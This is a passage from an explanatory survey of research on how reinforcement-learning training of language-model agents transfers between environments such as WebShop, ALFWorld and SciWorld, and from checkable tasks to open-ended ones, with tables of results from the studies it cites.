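| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
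| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60.1 points, 94% of the gain from training on hard tasks. This share was lowest in SearchQA, at 64%. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

The density ratio can't explain this transfer, because easy and hard tasks don't overlap. The parts they share can explain it, since every task in an environment uses the same commands and gets the same kinds of reply. An untrained model may fail easy and hard tasks alike because it handles these badly. If so, much of the 60.1 points comes from learning to use the shop's interface and less from learning to solve harder problems, though the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

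### From one environment to another

Xi and colleagues then tested each agent in the four environments it had not trained in. The 3B model trained on WebShop gained 72.56 points on WebShop and an average of 6.29 points in the other four environments. Across all five choices of training environment, the average gain in the other four was 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model. The table shows how much each kind of training changed the 7B model's scores.

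| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

These tests change the environment as well as the mix of goals. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under fixed rules from building new worlds with different commands, dynamics and observations. For example, WebShop accepts searches and clicks, while ALFWorld accepts commands such as "open" and "heat" and returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid one. A designer could apply the density-ratio bound by treating the environment as part of the goal, but every new environment would then have zero probability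 in training, so the bound would place no limit on the loss.

Transfer also depended on direction. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, about a third of the gain from training on WebShop itself. Training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by 2.1 points, about a seventh of the gain from training on SearchQA. A similarity score that is the same in both directions cannot predict this difference. In an example from the paper, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the agent trained on SearchQA had learned to search for the key details, a skill that WebShop also needs.

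The largest loss was on WebShop, where training on BabyAI cut the 7B model's score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to rely on BabyAI's interface, which lists the available actions at every step. Such an agent does well in training but has trouble on tasks without the list, like an agent that learned a proxy goal. But the 3B model had the same list in training, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, so the list can't be the whole explanation.

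### Training in several environments

Training in a second environment repaired that loss. After training on BabyAI and then WebShop, the 7B model scored 83.6 on WebShop and 90.7 on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues tried all 20 ordered pairs of environments and found little forgetting. The score in the first environment fell by at most 9.3 points, usually by much less.

They also say that the second stage matches or exceeds training in that environment alone, but in their detailed results it did so in only 5 of the 20 orders. It fell short by about 6 points or less in 13 others, and by 13.2 points in the worst case, BabyAI after ALFWorld.

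Good results in two environments did not guarantee good results in a third. An agent trained on ALFWorld and then WebShop scored 49.7 on BabyAI, below the untrained model's 67.0. The order of training also mattered. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft, but one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0. When training included all five environments, the order made little difference to the final scores, and training in sequence did about as well as mixing all the data. This fits the idea of coverage, since every test environment was then also a training environment.

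### Which training environments do the least harm

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked which environments to train an agent in when nobody knows where it will be deployed. They used Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target on a grid) and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory).

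The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, and reinforcement learning alone didn't change that. This is a failure of behaviour coverage. Liu and colleagues therefore added a warm-up in which the model imitated expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with its own earlier attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. They then trained it in one environment and tested it in the other three. The table shows success rates in per cent.

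| Further training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training in one environment lowered success in every other one, whereas most of the transfers that Xi and colleagues measured were positive. The two studies used different models, which may explain the difference. The warm-up may also matter, because the model had only just learned about SciWorld. Neither study tests these explanations.

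ALFWorld resembles SciWorld more than Sokoban does, since ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms. Yet training on ALFWorld lowered success in SciWorld to 10.0%, while training on Sokoban lowered it only to 13.0%. When Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban for twice as long, to bring its in-domain gain above ALFWorld's, success in SciWorld fell to 9.7%. The longer Sokoban training still lowered success in WebShop less than ALFWorld did.

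Liu and colleagues looked for properties that the less harmful environments share and chose two, state richness and planning complexity. They measured richness by the average length of a state in characters, and complexity by the average number of steps per run, counting failed runs as 50 steps. They ranked the training environments on each test and added up the ranks, so a low total means that training in that environment did relatively little harm to success in others.

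| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per run | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Neither property alone puts the four environments in the right order. The rank correlation is 0.4 for richness and 0.6 for steps per run, where 1 means that two orderings agree completely and random orderings average 0. With only four environments, a random ordering would reach at least 0.6 about one time in five. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

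*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) gives stronger evidence against textual similarity as a measure of coverage. It trained agents to answer questions by searching articles about fictional worlds generated by simple rules. The articles shared no facts with the real world, but the agents improved on real search benchmarks, and on newer ones they often beat agents trained on real-world data. The number of facts an agent had to chain together affected transfer more than the other kinds of complexity did. Grouping the questions by procedure, rather than by shared facts, would put the fictional and real ones together.

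### Irrelevant details and explicit reasoning

To test richness directly, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the states in half of the training runs. The task, commands and rewards stayed the same. Total success in the untrained environments was higher with the added details in all six comparisons, by 6% to 33% when calculated from the individual success rates. The details reduced the damage from reinforcement learning, but in 14 of the 15 individual tests the agent still did worse than before that training.

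This is better evidence than the correlation, because only the text of the states changed. It doesn't show that length is the cause, because the details also vary from run to run, which may stop the agent from relying on fixed phrases. One suggested version describes a monitor displaying a random page from WebShop, which would give the agent practice at reading text from another environment.

Step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect in some cases. Agents normally wrote out their reasoning before each action. When Liu and colleagues turned this off for training on ALFWorld, success on WebShop was 1.0%, compared with 30.5% with reasoning (17.8% in another table in the paper). Turning it off changed success on ALFWorld itself much less, and for one starting model raised it from 73% to 77%. An agent can apparently learn to map familiar text directly to the right command, which is useless once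 the text changes. However, agents trained on WebShop did better on Sokoban without reasoning.

### Coverage from earlier training

Liu and colleagues compared the model that had the warm-up with one that had only brief training on WebShop. The warm-up made some skills more durable and others less durable.

| Training, then test | Change without warm-up | Change with warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, then WebShop (in the warm-up) | −56% | −11% |
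| WebShop, then ALFWorld (in the warm-up) | −58% | −22% |
| WebShop, then Sokoban (not in the warm-up) | +2% | −36% |

The percentages are relative to each model's own success rate before reinforcement learning. For WebShop and ALFWorld, the warm-up used the model's own attempts, including failed ones, so even training on flawed attempts in an environment seems to protect performance there.

For a language model, the goals set during reinforcement learning are only part of the relevant training distribution. The rest includes the warm-up and the pre-training text, whose coverage nobody has measured task by task. An agent may succeed on a task absent from reinforcement learning because earlier training included something similar. It may also lose a skill from earlier training that later training doesn't exercise. In both cases, a density ratio calculated from the reinforcement-learning tasks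 alone is misleading.

### Larger agents

The models in these two studies have at most 8 billion parameters. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. It improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On two of these, the agent used a harness it had not trained with, meaning the program that supplies the model's tools, instructions and control loop. Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, where the agent builds complete systems over several hours, it rose from 1 to 5 tasks out of 20.

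A new interface therefore doesn't always prevent transfer. The agent was close to success before training, and on one benchmark its median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. After training, it missed fewer requirements, tested its work against the request and broke less existing code. Mehta and colleagues conclude that a way of finishing work had transferred, since the model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

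All six benchmarks involve computer work similar to the training tasks, so they are a milder test than moving from a household to a shop. The results also come from Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks. Mehta and colleagues cite a more distant transfer from their earlier work, where training on office tasks without programming raised success on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, from 20.5% to 26.3%. The results could differ from those of the smaller models because of model size, broader pre-training or the similarity between the training and test tasks, and no experiment here varies these separately.

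Other work has varied the number of training environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters got better at using unfamiliar tools as the number of environments grew from 50 to 85, with diminishing returns. *CUA-Gym* (2026) spread 3,000 recordings over 80 computer environments instead of 10 and got a modest improvement.

How the environments fit together may matter more. *CompoWorld* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 1,000 recordings, either from separate environments or from combinations of them. Training on combinations gave better results in all four comparisons, including a score of 33.3 instead of 12.8 on AutomationBench. On two of the benchmarks, training on separate environments made the model slightly worse than it was before training. This resembles the example of the loaded robot on the ramp, where practice on each part separately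 gave no evidence about how the parts interact.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Much of this training uses tasks that a program can grade, such as by running tests on code or comparing an answer with the right one. People also want help with essays, advice and research questions, which have no such test. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied transfer between the two kinds of task in a 4-billion-parameter model. They varied the 5,000 training prompts and the grader independently. The grader was either an automatic checker or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences. The first two score columns are for mathematics and programming, and the last is a win rate in open-ended conversation, judged by another language model.

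| Prompts and grader | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on tasks with checkable answers partly carried over to conversation. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts still fell short, reaching only 30.3. Training on conversation carried over almost completely to mathematics and programming. A checker gives the same score to every answer with the right result, so the model can't learn from those scores which answer a reader would prefer. Because this limit comes from how answers are graded, changing the mix of prompts can't remove it.

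The reward model and the judge may both score the same kinds of answers highly, which would exaggerate the advantage of training on conversation. A similar advantage remained on another benchmark after a correction for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8), so these features don't explain it. The study tested single answers, not agents that act over many steps.

Transfer between checkable subjects can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They compressed each model's learned changes to less than a kilobyte, which leaves little room for memorising the training prompts. This let them prove lower limits on accuracy for new prompts from the same distribution.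 The limits were 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy.

For a different target distribution, their guarantee needs m graded prompts from that target, with n attempts at each. With probability at least 1 − δ,

target accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

With 4,096 prompts, 64 attempts at each and 95% confidence, the deduction is 2.4 points. The training distribution doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee comes entirely from testing on the target. The guaranteed accuracy was higher than the untrained model's accuracy in nine of the 12 pairs of subjects. It was 25.9 points higher when the model was trained on mathematics and tested on general knowledge, but 4 points lower when it was trained on database queries and tested on mathematics.

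If open-ended work matters, a developer can also train on it directly. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a model compare pieces of creative writing using a changing list of criteria and trained on the results. People preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks for the most capable agents. It cites an experiment from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents were given the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall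 scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the budget. A second model failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers from one point in time can show a gap but cannot show that it is growing. The agents used models from mid-2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. Agents can also complete some long, messy tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built an iPhone app and published it in the App Store with one avoidable human intervention.

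The research questions may be harder, so the failures on them don't show that skills from checkable training failed to transfer. To test for transfer, researchers would need to give an agent the same open-ended questions before and after training on checkable tasks alone, as Yin and colleagues did with conversation.
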